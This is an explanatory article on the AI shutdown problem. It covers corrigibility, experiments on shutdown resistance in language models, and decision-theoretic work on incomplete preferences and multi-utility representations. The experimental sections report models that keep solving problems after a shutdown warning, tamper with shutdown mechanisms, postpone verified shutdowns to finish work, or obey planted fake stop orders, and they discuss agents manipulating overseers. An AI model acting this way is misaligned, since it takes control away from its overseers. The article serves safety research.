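# Incomplete Preferences in AI Agents and the Shutdown Problem

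## The shutdown problem and what it means to lack a preference

The shutdown problem is the open problem in AI safety of how to build an artificial agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. An agent here is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a language model that repairs software on its own. The worry is about agents capable enough to interfere with their own off switch. One proposed solution comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice, and relies on incomplete preferences. An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them as equal. Such gaps can arise by accident, for instance when an agent judges its options by several conflicting standards, and engineers can also try to create them on purpose.

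A leading statement of the problem comes from the philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*. It asks for an agent that meets three conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The third condition keeps the problem from being trivial, since a program that does nothing meets the first two. Thornley includes it because, if the only agents that allow shutdown are useless, some developers will build useful agents that don't allow it.

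Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain the ban on causing shutdown. An agent with enough to gain from shutdown might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this half of the condition, arguing that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right if the agent reports a fault and asks people to stop it, but wrong if it misbehaves until they do.

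Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem as a small part of a larger one, which they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of correction from outside. They require at least that it

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage;
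- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Thornley asks for less, since an agent could satisfy the three shutdown conditions and still refuse to be retrained or leave a broken button unrepaired. Soares and colleagues also focused on shutdown, because it is a crude form of correction that is simple enough to model mathematically. The button in all this work stands for any channel through which people can order an agent to stop, and Soares and colleagues did not expect engineers to install literal buttons on real agents.

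### Why an agent might interfere

The shutdown problem does not come up for most software. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no information about the people who could switch it off and no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. An agent that can model its overseers and act on the world through a web browser or a robot arm could copy itself to another server, disable the switch, or talk its overseers out of using it. Whether it shuts down therefore depends partly on its own preferences.

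Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line that Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume that the agent has a survival instinct. Soares and colleagues state it for agents that maximise a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number. For almost any such function, the agent can reach a higher number if it keeps operating, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

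Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals, which could include respect for human wishes, so staying on may serve one goal without serving the whole set. This is a fair logical objection, and it shifts the dispute to whether developers can reliably give an agent the right set of goals. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that they can count on doing so. Even a plain aversion to resisting shutdown is complicated to train, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it avoids being shut down early by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by doing good work.

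Soares and colleagues also dislike the idea of penalising bad behaviour. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that has no incentive to interfere in the first place.

### Shutdown resistance in current models

Some of today's language models fail to shut down when told to. According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive study is Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that fetching the next problem would trigger its shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted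 88% to 95% of the time.

Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though it stayed at 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell only to 67% when they added that the order applied even if it interrupted the current task. It fell to 2% only when they gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

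Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had already replied to an early report of the experiment. According to Thorstad, they told three leading models exactly how to shut down, and the resistance disappeared. It did not return even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Much of the original result is therefore due to ambiguous instructions, which told the models to finish the problems and to allow shutdown without making clear which took priority. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that the resistance that remained after the first clarification came largely from one model.

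All of this counts against a drive to survive, but much less against Russell's argument about the coffee, which doesn't assume such a drive. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving as his argument predicts. The reply does show that when people state a goal in the prompt, they can also state an exception there. They could not add an exception this way to a goal that the model had acquired in training.

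Newer models mostly do better. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Fable 5, half-finished programming work and an order to stop. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, they refused, postponed stopping or carried on working in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with software developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model.

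Some of these failures had causes other than doubt about who was giving the order. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it.

Without the signature check, the rates were generally much higher. On the benchmark where Qwen had done worst, its rate rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23.0%. It is hard to know how much to blame the models for this, because an agent that obeys every stop order is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues planted a fake stop order in the data a model was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen stopped in none.

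These newer figures bear only on the first of Thornley's conditions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would have scored as fully compliant. Schlatter and colleagues came closer to testing the second condition, since some of the models they studied tampered with the shutdown mechanism itself. Low rates of open refusal are good news, but they don't measure the behaviour that most concerns people who work on the problem.

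### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would seem to have no reason to interfere with being shut down. But there are two ways to lack a preference, and they have very different consequences.

An option is anything an agent can have a preference about, such as an action (turning left), a trajectory (a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown), or a lottery (an assignment of probabilities to trajectories). Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time it faced the two, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. This definition doesn't depend on any feelings the agent may have, which suits the purpose, since people who want to switch a machine off care about what it does.

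Decision theorists more often start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. There are four cases, because the agent may weakly prefer X to Y, Y to X, both, or neither.

| | Weakly prefers Y to X | Does not weakly prefer Y to X |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly prefers X to Y** | Indifferent | Prefers X |
| **Does not weakly prefer X to Y** | Prefers Y | Preferential gap |

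An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also weakly prefers X to Z. Preferences can be transitive without being complete.

If an agent sometimes picks one of two options and sometimes the other, it could be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two. Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem*, which shares its main title with the journal article, builds this test into its definitions. An agent is indifferent between two options if any improvement or worsening of either one, however slight, would produce a preference. It has a preferential gap if it would still lack a preference after at least one such change.

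Thornley uses ice cream to illustrate the difference between indifference and a gap. A customer has no preference between pistachio and mint. The shop then offers mint with chocolate chips, which the customer reliably chooses over plain mint. If the customer had been indifferent between pistachio and mint, they would now prefer mint choc chip to pistachio, just as they would prefer one of two identical scoops of mint if only that one got chips. But the customer may well still have no preference between pistachio and mint choc chip. In that case the original lack of preference was a gap, and pistachio and mint are incomparable for this customer.

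An improvement that leaves the choice open is enough to establish a gap, but one that settles the choice does not establish indifference, because a smaller improvement might have left it open.

No single scale of value can represent the customer's three attitudes. Suppose a utility function *u* gave each flavour a real number, with one flavour preferred to another exactly when its number was higher. The customer has no preference between pistachio and mint, so neither number is higher, and *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint). The customer also has no preference between pistachio and mint choc chip, so *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint choc chip), and therefore *u*(mint) = *u*(mint choc chip). But the customer prefers mint choc chip to mint, which requires *u*(mint choc chip) > *u*(mint), a contradiction.

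Thornley concludes that numbers cannot represent the customer's preferences, not that the customer is confused, and this seems the better reading. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so numbers cannot represent the fourth case in the table. The customer's preferences do not violate transitivity either. The customer ranks only one pair among the three flavours, preferring mint choc chip to mint, so there is no second ranking to combine with it. Transitivity would fail only if "lacks a preference" had to behave like "equals", and for gaps it does not.

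An agent has complete preferences, with no gaps, if it always picks the option that scores highest on a single numerical scale and picks at random only when scores tie.

Gaps also differ in size. The customer's gap is local because it would close if the shop made the mint bad enough, for example by adding raisins, as Thornley suggests. A global gap remains after any improvement or worsening of the options. Thornley wants global gaps between trajectories that end at different times.

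Shutdown times show why we would want an agent to have preferential gaps rather than indifference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down at noon and working until evening. If the extra work becomes a little more productive, the agent prefers to keep working, and if it becomes a little less productive, the agent prefers to stop at noon. Almost any change ends the agent's indifference about shutdown, a difficulty that Soares and colleagues and Thornley have each turned into theorems. If the agent instead had a gap between the two options, it would still have no preference after the change.

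That falls short of a guarantee. An agent seldom chooses its shutdown time directly. It chooses actions that make an early or late shutdown more or less likely, and lacking a preference between two outcomes does not by itself determine how the agent will treat a gamble between them. A gap in its preferences may not last once the agent notices that it could do better without one, and a gap that arises by accident may not be where overseers need it. This leaves the question of whether missing preferences, accidental or designed, can make an agent safe to switch off.

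## How several reward models or values leave options unranked

An agent that judges its options by more than one standard can have preferential gaps that nobody designed. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgements to give outputs numerical scores. Many now use several reward models, for instance one for helpfulness and one for safety, and their scores can conflict. Whether the agent ends up with gaps depends on how it combines the scores.

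### Ways of combining two scores

Suppose two reward models score three answers to a question, one for helpfulness and the other for safety. In that order, answer A scores (8, 3), B scores (5, 6), and A+ scores (9, 4). A+ is better than A on both criteria. The helpfulness model ranks A and A+ above B, and the safety model ranks B above both. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out that, in general, no single score can reproduce the ordering of every criterion, so any way of combining them must depart from at least one of those orderings.

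A common method is scalarisation, which turns the scores into one number, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding. If helpfulness gets weight *w* and safety gets 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- A: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- B: 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*
- A+: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*

With equal weights, A and B both score 5.5 and A+ scores 6.5. A fixed weighted sum always produces complete preferences, because it puts every option on a single numerical scale. The tie between A and B is indifference, since the slightest improvement to either would break it.

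Pareto dominance compares options without weighting the criteria. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. A+ dominates A, but neither of them dominates B or is dominated by it. When each of two options scores higher than the other on some criterion, the rule leaves them unranked, however lopsided the trade-off. An answer that scored (100, 5.9) would not dominate B, because it would score 0.1 lower on safety.

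There is a middle course, which is to let the weight lie anywhere in a range. The agent then prefers one option to another if the option does at least as well at every weight in the range and better at some. A beats B when *w* is above 0.5, and A+ beats B when *w* is above one third, which gives these results:

| Helpfulness weight | A against B | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | Tie | A+ wins |
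| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | Incomparable | A+ wins |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 (Pareto dominance) | Incomparable | Incomparable |

The wider the range, the more A has to improve before the agent prefers it to B. If the range extends a distance *h* either side of 0.5, A has to gain 6*h* points on each criterion. That is 0.6 points for the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1.2 points for the range from 0.3 to 0.7. A+ is one point better than A on each criterion, so the agent prefers A+ to B with the narrower range but not with the wider one.

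Under this rule, an agent with a range of weights is indifferent between two options only if they have identical scores on both criteria. Options with different scores tie at one weight at most, so the agent is never indifferent about a trade-off.

### Why the weights are a judgement

All these sums treat a point of helpfulness and a point of safety as comparable amounts, but there is no reason to think they are when the reward models were trained separately. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. They also note that stretching or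 squeezing the scores with any monotone transformation doesn't change the ranking of answers.

Adding a constant to a model's scores doesn't affect how the agent compares answers to the same prompt, but multiplying them by a constant can. Doubling all the safety scores in the example gives A (8, 6), B (5, 12) and A+ (9, 8). The safety model still ranks the three answers in the same order, but at equal weights A now loses to B, and A+ only ties with B. Doubling the safety scores has the same effect as doubling the weight on safety.

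In the Bradley–Terry model, a given difference in score always corresponds to the same odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, so one could argue that the model does fix a unit. But those odds measure how predictably people choose, not how much the choice matters. For example, nearly everyone might prefer an answer with one fewer spelling mistake, even though the difference is minor.

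A raw sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example in which people prefer one answer to a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two criteria, and prefer a second answer 99% of the time on one criterion but only 45% on the other. The two answers have the same total raw score. The researchers propose adding the logarithms of these probabilities instead, which favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. This sum is more principled, but it is still a single number, and part of the judgement now lies in choosing the reference answers. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness, a score that beat about 85% of the model's own attempts.

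People who train models on several rewards often face the scale problem. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes how a medical model was trained, identifies mismatched scales as the main obstacle to optimising several rewards together, because the reward with the largest numerical range dominates the sum. A simple remedy is to rescale each reward by its minimum and maximum, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that this requires knowing the range in advance.

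In *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead rescale the rewards during training. They start from GRPO, a training algorithm that has a model write a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces each answer according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If developers add the rewards together before this comparison, they lose information. For example, in a group of two where one answer earns no rewards, the training signal is the same whether the other answer earns one reward or two. Liu and colleagues standardise each reward separately and then take a weighted sum, which preserves this difference.

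Their method still has to set an exchange rate between the rewards, and that rate depends on which other answers are in the group. With equal weights, A and B tie when they are the only answers. Adding A+ to the group gives B a score of −0.03 and A a score of −0.55, so B now beats A. This happens because A+ changes the spread of both sets of scores, making a point of safety worth more than a point of helpfulness. This may be fine for training, but it would be hard to defend as a view about how much safety matters.

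Even deliberately chosen weights may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. They had more success withholding the easy reward until the harder one reached a threshold, which is a step towards giving the harder objective strict priority.

### Eckersley's case for leaving some options unranked

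Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that some values may have no satisfactory trade-off, however well developers judge the weights. His evidence came from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Philosophers in that field have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of principles, each of which most people find compelling. The proofs construct a series of outcomes that the principles rank in a cycle. Together, the principles rank each outcome at least as high as the one before it, but they also rank the first above the last.

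Eckersley thought that learning from human feedback would not help, because a trained network that outputs a complete ranking also has to violate one of the principles. He concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical resources, should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. He thought they should instead use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, or probabilities over several complete orders.

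Both approaches must fall short of the principles by some minimum amount. A partial order must leave at least two of the principles in the cycle without a definite verdict, because if it left only one, transitivity along the rest of the cycle would settle that comparison. With probabilities, every complete order must violate at least one of the *n* principles, so their chances of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances must be 1/*n* or more. In a three-step cycle, some principle has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

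Eckersley ended with two conjectures that bear on shutdown. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of those objectives. He did not prove either conjecture. The exception in the second is a serious problem, because shutdown threatens almost any objective an agent could have.

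Suppose an agent scores (8, 3) if it finishes a task and (2, 3) if it lets people stop it halfway. Finishing is at least as good at every weight, so the agent prefers to finish no matter how wide the range is. If the safety model rewards compliance, stopping might score (2, 9) instead. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent then has a gap between finishing and stopping. But if the helpfulness of finishing rises from 8 to 12, finishing scores higher at every weight in the range. Conflicting values can therefore produce a gap about shutdown by accident. Thornley wants gaps that remain whatever the stakes, but this one disappears once the work is valuable enough.

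### Wang's Identification Problem

The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a paper he revised in 2026, argues that current AI agents cannot even detect that two options are incomparable. He calls this the Identification Problem, and he calls a choice between such options a hard choice. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent designed as an optimiser chooses by outputting the best result for its objectives.
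2. With several objectives, it either scalarises them or lists the Pareto-optimal options, which are those that no other option dominates.
3. Scalarisation presupposes complete preferences, so it can never find two options incomparable.
4. Pareto optimality does not mark incomparability either, because two options can both be Pareto-optimal when the agent prefers one, when it is indifferent, and when it has a gap.
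5. No later step in the process supplies the missing distinction.
6. So agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices.

Wang illustrates scalarisation with self-driving cars, whose planners typically add weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one objective. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the results express a defensible ethical view. He illustrates Pareto optimality with a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donor livers across the United States. They identified the policies that no other policy dominated and left policymakers to choose among them.

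The fourth premise is easy to confirm with the three answers. A+ and B are Pareto-optimal and A is not, for each of three agents with different preferences. An agent with equal weights prefers A+ to B, one that puts a third of the weight on helpfulness is indifferent between them, and one with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 has a gap between them.

The fifth premise is the weakest. An agent that compares totals across a range of weights still does arithmetic on scores, yet it leaves some options unranked. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review a family of older decision methods that can declare options incomparable, for example by ranking one option above another only when two different points of view agree. So Wang's argument works better as a criticism of how engineers usually build agents than as a limit on what optimisers could do, as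 his own remedy suggests.

He expects three kinds of trouble from agents that cannot identify hard choices, and he calls the most important one "blockage". If human values have no precise exchange rate, then an agent that needs one cannot match those values, however well its developers train it. This problem differs from moral disagreement or uncertainty, because a panel of ethicists could agree with complete confidence that no single set of weights is correct.

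Untrustworthiness concerns how people regard the agent. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and we would think something was wrong with a student who found this easy. Wang suggests that we would similarly hesitate to entrust decisions to a machine that never finds a choice hard. This seems the weakest of the three, since a machine could earn the same trust by imitating hesitation. Wang himself says that differing from people is not in itself an objection, since we have been content to use ordinary software, which has never identified hard choices.

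The data that developers learn from can be unreliable. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may prefer Lisbon, they may have picked arbitrarily, or they may have found the choice hard and talked themselves into a preference. Their behaviour is the same in each case. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that annotators usually have to choose one of two answers even when they find them incomparable. These annotators may choose differently on another day, so the system that learns from them may treat them as irrational.

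### Whether language models notice hard choices

Language models complicate the argument because they will describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a model helping someone choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would write, and has no preferences of its own about seafood or architecture to weigh. Training a model on several objectives, or on a written set of principles, doesn't change this, because developers settle the trade-offs during training with rewards combined into a single number. The model's probabilities don't show whether a choice is hard either, since an even split between two answers could come from a gap in its preferences, a tie or uncertainty.

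In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026) tested an easier task, which was noticing gaps in preferences that someone else has stated. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B rankings of single items and asked about bundles of them. When the rankings left two bundles incomparable, all four models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. The models did this even when the favoured bundle had one item and the other had twenty.

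When given partial rankings of single items, Claude and Gemini tended to commit to an answer that the rankings did not support, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to declare items incomparable without fully searching for the link between them. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "not enough information" as an option, Gemini improved, but Claude began to choose it even when the answer was available. These results support Wang's doubts about relying on language models to label hard choices, but they provide little evidence about whether the models' own preferences have gaps.

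There is some evidence against him on that question. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models that sometimes chose in circles, preferring one item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A mixture of several orderings often explained these choices better than a single utility function with random errors. A model that switches between orderings could choose A on some occasions and B on others, and keep doing so after a small improvement to A. That would be a gap by Thornley's behavioural definition. Wang would disagree, because he thinks behaviour alone cannot separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. But the behavioural definition is probably the one that matters for switching a machine off.

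Wang also thinks that people cannot always step in. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. He thinks his three problems deserve most attention where decisions are less frequent and less urgent. Even there, an agent must recognise a choice as hard before it can refer it to a person. Wang also doubts that current agents could form a preference of their own by deliberating, a separate difficulty he calls the Resolution Problem.

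### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang's remedy is an ensemble of reward models, each of which combines the objectives with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings conflict, the choice is hard. Wang takes the idea from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury in which each member holds one permissible ranking. He offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested whether it is practical.

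It does what he wants on the three answers. Two models are enough, one with a helpfulness weight of 0.3 and the other with 0.7, because an option that scores higher than another at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. The two models rank A and B differently, and they still rank A+ and B differently, so the result passes the small-improvement test.

The ensemble still needs precise numbers. If the lowest permissible weight is 0.33, A+ and B are incomparable, but if it is 0.34, the agent prefers A+. Wang objects that our values don't determine an exact 50:50 split, but the same objection applies to 0.33. A range still represents our values more faithfully, because mistakes about its endpoints affect only borderline cases.

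Reward models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to values, which is a harder problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the criteria should be weighted equally, but the safety model is imprecise, and two copies of it score A's safety at 2.5 and 3.5. A's total is then 5.25 with one copy and 5.75 with the other, while B's is 5.5, so A and B are incomparable under the unanimity rule. If A improves by 0.2 on both criteria, its totals become 5.45 and 5.95, which still fall on either side of B's. This ensemble therefore also passes the small-improvement test, even though it contains no conflict of values.

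Real reward models do disagree like this. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models, independently trained on the same data, gave differing rewards to the same answers, although nobody had given the models different values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how separately developed reward models with similar training objectives ranked the same items, and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.55, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Leaving ties aside, two models disagreed on the order of more than a fifth of all pairs, on average.

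Wang recognises the distinction, saying that engineers who optimise under uncertain weights assume that one correct set of weights exists, whereas he assumes for his ensemble that none does. But this difference lies in the designer's beliefs and doesn't change the agent's output. The distinction matters in practice because more data should shrink a gap that comes from estimation error, so better training alone might remove it. Cailloux and Destercke similarly distinguish methods that treat incomparability as part of a person's preferences from methods that leave options unranked because they lack information about the person.

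Developers could tell whether options are unranked because of conflicting values or estimation error if they kept a separate reward model for each criterion, trained several copies of each, and tried several weightings on every copy. If all the copies give the same ranking under any given weighting but the ranking changes with the weighting, the conflict lies in the values. If the copies give different rankings under a single weighting, at least part of the problem is estimation error.

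Some recent systems implement parts of this approach. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for an answer. The distribution has several peaks more often when human raters disagree more strongly, so it can flag contested answers. This disagreement between people is a third source of conflict, besides permissible weights and estimation error. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) combines generative models, each trained on one objective, only when they produce an output, using weights the user supplies. Once the user has chosen the weights, the resulting ranking is as complete as one from any other weighted sum. But because the objectives stay separate until then, a developer could run the same models at both ends of a range of weights and see which outputs win at both.

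## Formal representations of partial preferences

Developers need a way to represent preferential gaps formally, whether to build them into an agent or to find the ones it already has. A single utility function can't represent them, as the ice cream example showed. Decision theorists have several alternatives, which differ in how much of an agent's behaviour they capture and how much data and computation they require.

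### Preorders

Formal representations usually start with a preorder, a weak preference relation ≽ that is transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself). A preorder need not be complete. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, divides a preorder into strict, indifferent and incomparable parts, which correspond to the agent's preferences, its cases of indifference and its gaps. The customer's preorder ranks mint choc chip above mint and each flavour equal to itself, and contains no other rankings.

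McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, themselves thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealisation. The mathematician Robert Aumann thought that all the axioms described real people poorly, but that completeness was hard to accept even as an ideal.

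### What a single function can still do

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of expected utility theory that drops this axiom. He looked for a single utility function that respects the preferences the agent does have. If the agent prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q*, then *p* must have the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent is indifferent between the lotteries, their expected utilities must be equal.

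These conditions hold in only one direction. When *p* has the higher expected utility, the agent may prefer *p*, or it may have a gap. For the customer, we could set pistachio at 5, mint at 5 and mint choc chip at 6, which respects their one preference. Setting pistachio at 0 or 9 would also respect it, so we can't tell from the numbers which flavours the customer can't compare.

Such a function can still guide choice because, as Evren notes, an agent that picks the lottery with the highest expected utility never picks one when it prefers another on offer. But the agent would then behave as if its preferences were complete. A customer who chose by the numbers above would take mint choc chip over pistachio every time, which counts as a preference under Thornley's behavioural definition. An agent whose safety depends on a preferential gap would therefore never show that gap in its behaviour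 if it chose by a single function of this kind.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (1964), Aumann corrected one of his theorems, which was false as stated but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. Later theorists made sets of functions central to the theory.

### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed when a set of utility functions captures an agent's preferences over lotteries exactly. Write E(*p*, *u*) for the expected utility of lottery *p* under the function *u*. The theorem gives conditions under which there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

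*p* ≽ *q* if and only if E(*p*, *u*) ≥ E(*q*, *u*) for every *u* in *U*.

This condition holds in both directions, unlike Aumann's. The agent ranks *p* at least as high as *q* exactly when every function assigns *p* at least as high a value as *q*, and it has a gap exactly when one function assigns *p* a higher value and another assigns *q* a higher value.

The theorem needs three axioms:

- **Preorder.** The relation ≽ is reflexive and transitive.
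- **Independence.** For any third lottery *r* and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, *p* ≽ *q* if and only if α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≽ α*q* + (1 − α)*r*. Mixing the same thing into both lotteries, in the same proportion, changes nothing.
- **Continuity.** If one sequence of lotteries approaches *p* and another approaches *q*, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then *p* ≽ *q*. A ranking that holds all the way along can't vanish at the limit.

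Independence preserves preferential gaps as well as preferences. Suppose an agent has a gap between an early and a late shutdown, and some action changes which one occurs in only 1% of cases. The outcome in the other 99% is the same whether or not the agent acts, so the agent also has a gap between acting and not acting.

Continuity rules out strict priority. An agent that puts safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties would give up any amount of helpfulness for even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a safe outcome. When that increase reaches zero, the ranking suddenly reverses because helpfulness now breaks the tie. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) proves a related result, that a set of such preferences cannot have the standard representation with one utility per attribute.

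The axioms suffice for a geometric reason. If each lottery is written as a list of probabilities, subtracting *q* from *p* gives the direction of a move from *q* to *p*. By independence, whether a move is acceptable depends only on its direction, not on its starting point or distance. By transitivity, the agent also accepts any combination of two acceptable moves, so the acceptable directions form a convex cone. By continuity, the cone includes its boundary, so it is closed. Any closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function, since it contains the directions in which that function's expected value doesn't fall. A move is therefore acceptable exactly when it doesn't lower the expected value of any of these functions. If the agent's preferences are complete and it isn't indifferent to everything, the cone is itself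 a half-space and one function is enough. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, points out that several of the main proofs in this field use this strategy implicitly.

Dubra and colleagues handled infinite sets of outcomes by assuming that the outcomes form a compact metric space, roughly a closed and bounded one, and by using a suitable notion of continuity. They left open whether the result holds for lotteries that each involve finitely many outcomes drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti showed that it holds if the set is countable, meaning that its members can be arranged in a finite or infinite list, and that it can fail otherwise. McCarthy and colleagues had earlier found a similar divide in a more abstract setting. The set of all finite texts is countable, so this limitation does not apply when outcomes are described in words.

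### Two functions and a coin toss

Two utility functions are enough for the ice cream customer. In the table, vanilla joins the three original flavours.

| Flavour | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | 2 | 8 |
| Mint | 7 | 3 |
| Mint choc chip | 8 | 4 |
| Vanilla | 4 | 5 |

Both functions rank mint choc chip above mint, but they differ on whether pistachio ranks above either. Together they reproduce all three of the customer's attitudes.

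Suppose the shop offers to toss a fair coin and serve pistachio on heads and mint choc chip on tails. The toss has an expected utility of (2 + 8)/2 = 5 under *u*₁ and (8 + 4)/2 = 6 under *u*₂. Both exceed vanilla's utilities of 4 and 5, so the customer prefers the toss to vanilla. Yet vanilla is incomparable with both pistachio and mint choc chip, so an agent can prefer a gamble to a sure thing without preferring any of the gamble's prizes to it.

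The set *U* is unique only up to certain changes. Multiplying a function in *U* by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no ranking, and neither does adding to *U* a weighted average of functions already in it. If one lottery has higher expected utility than another under both *u*₁ and *u*₂, it also does under every weighted average of them. We therefore can't tell from the customer's comparisons between lotteries whether *U* contains only these two functions or also their weighted averages.

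Finitely many functions give only local gaps, unless there is a limit on how good outcomes can be. Without a limit, some improvement to pistachio would be large enough for every function to rank it higher. The global gaps that Thornley wants between trajectories ending at different times may therefore need an infinite set. Suppose an agent can shut down only at noon or in the evening, and let *u* measure the quality of its work. For every real number *k*, positive or negative, the set contains a function that scores each trajectory by *u* and adds *k* if it ends in the evening. All the functions rank trajectories that end at the same time in the same order, because *k* is added to all of them or none. If two trajectories end at different times, each scores higher for some values of *k*, however good the work in the other.

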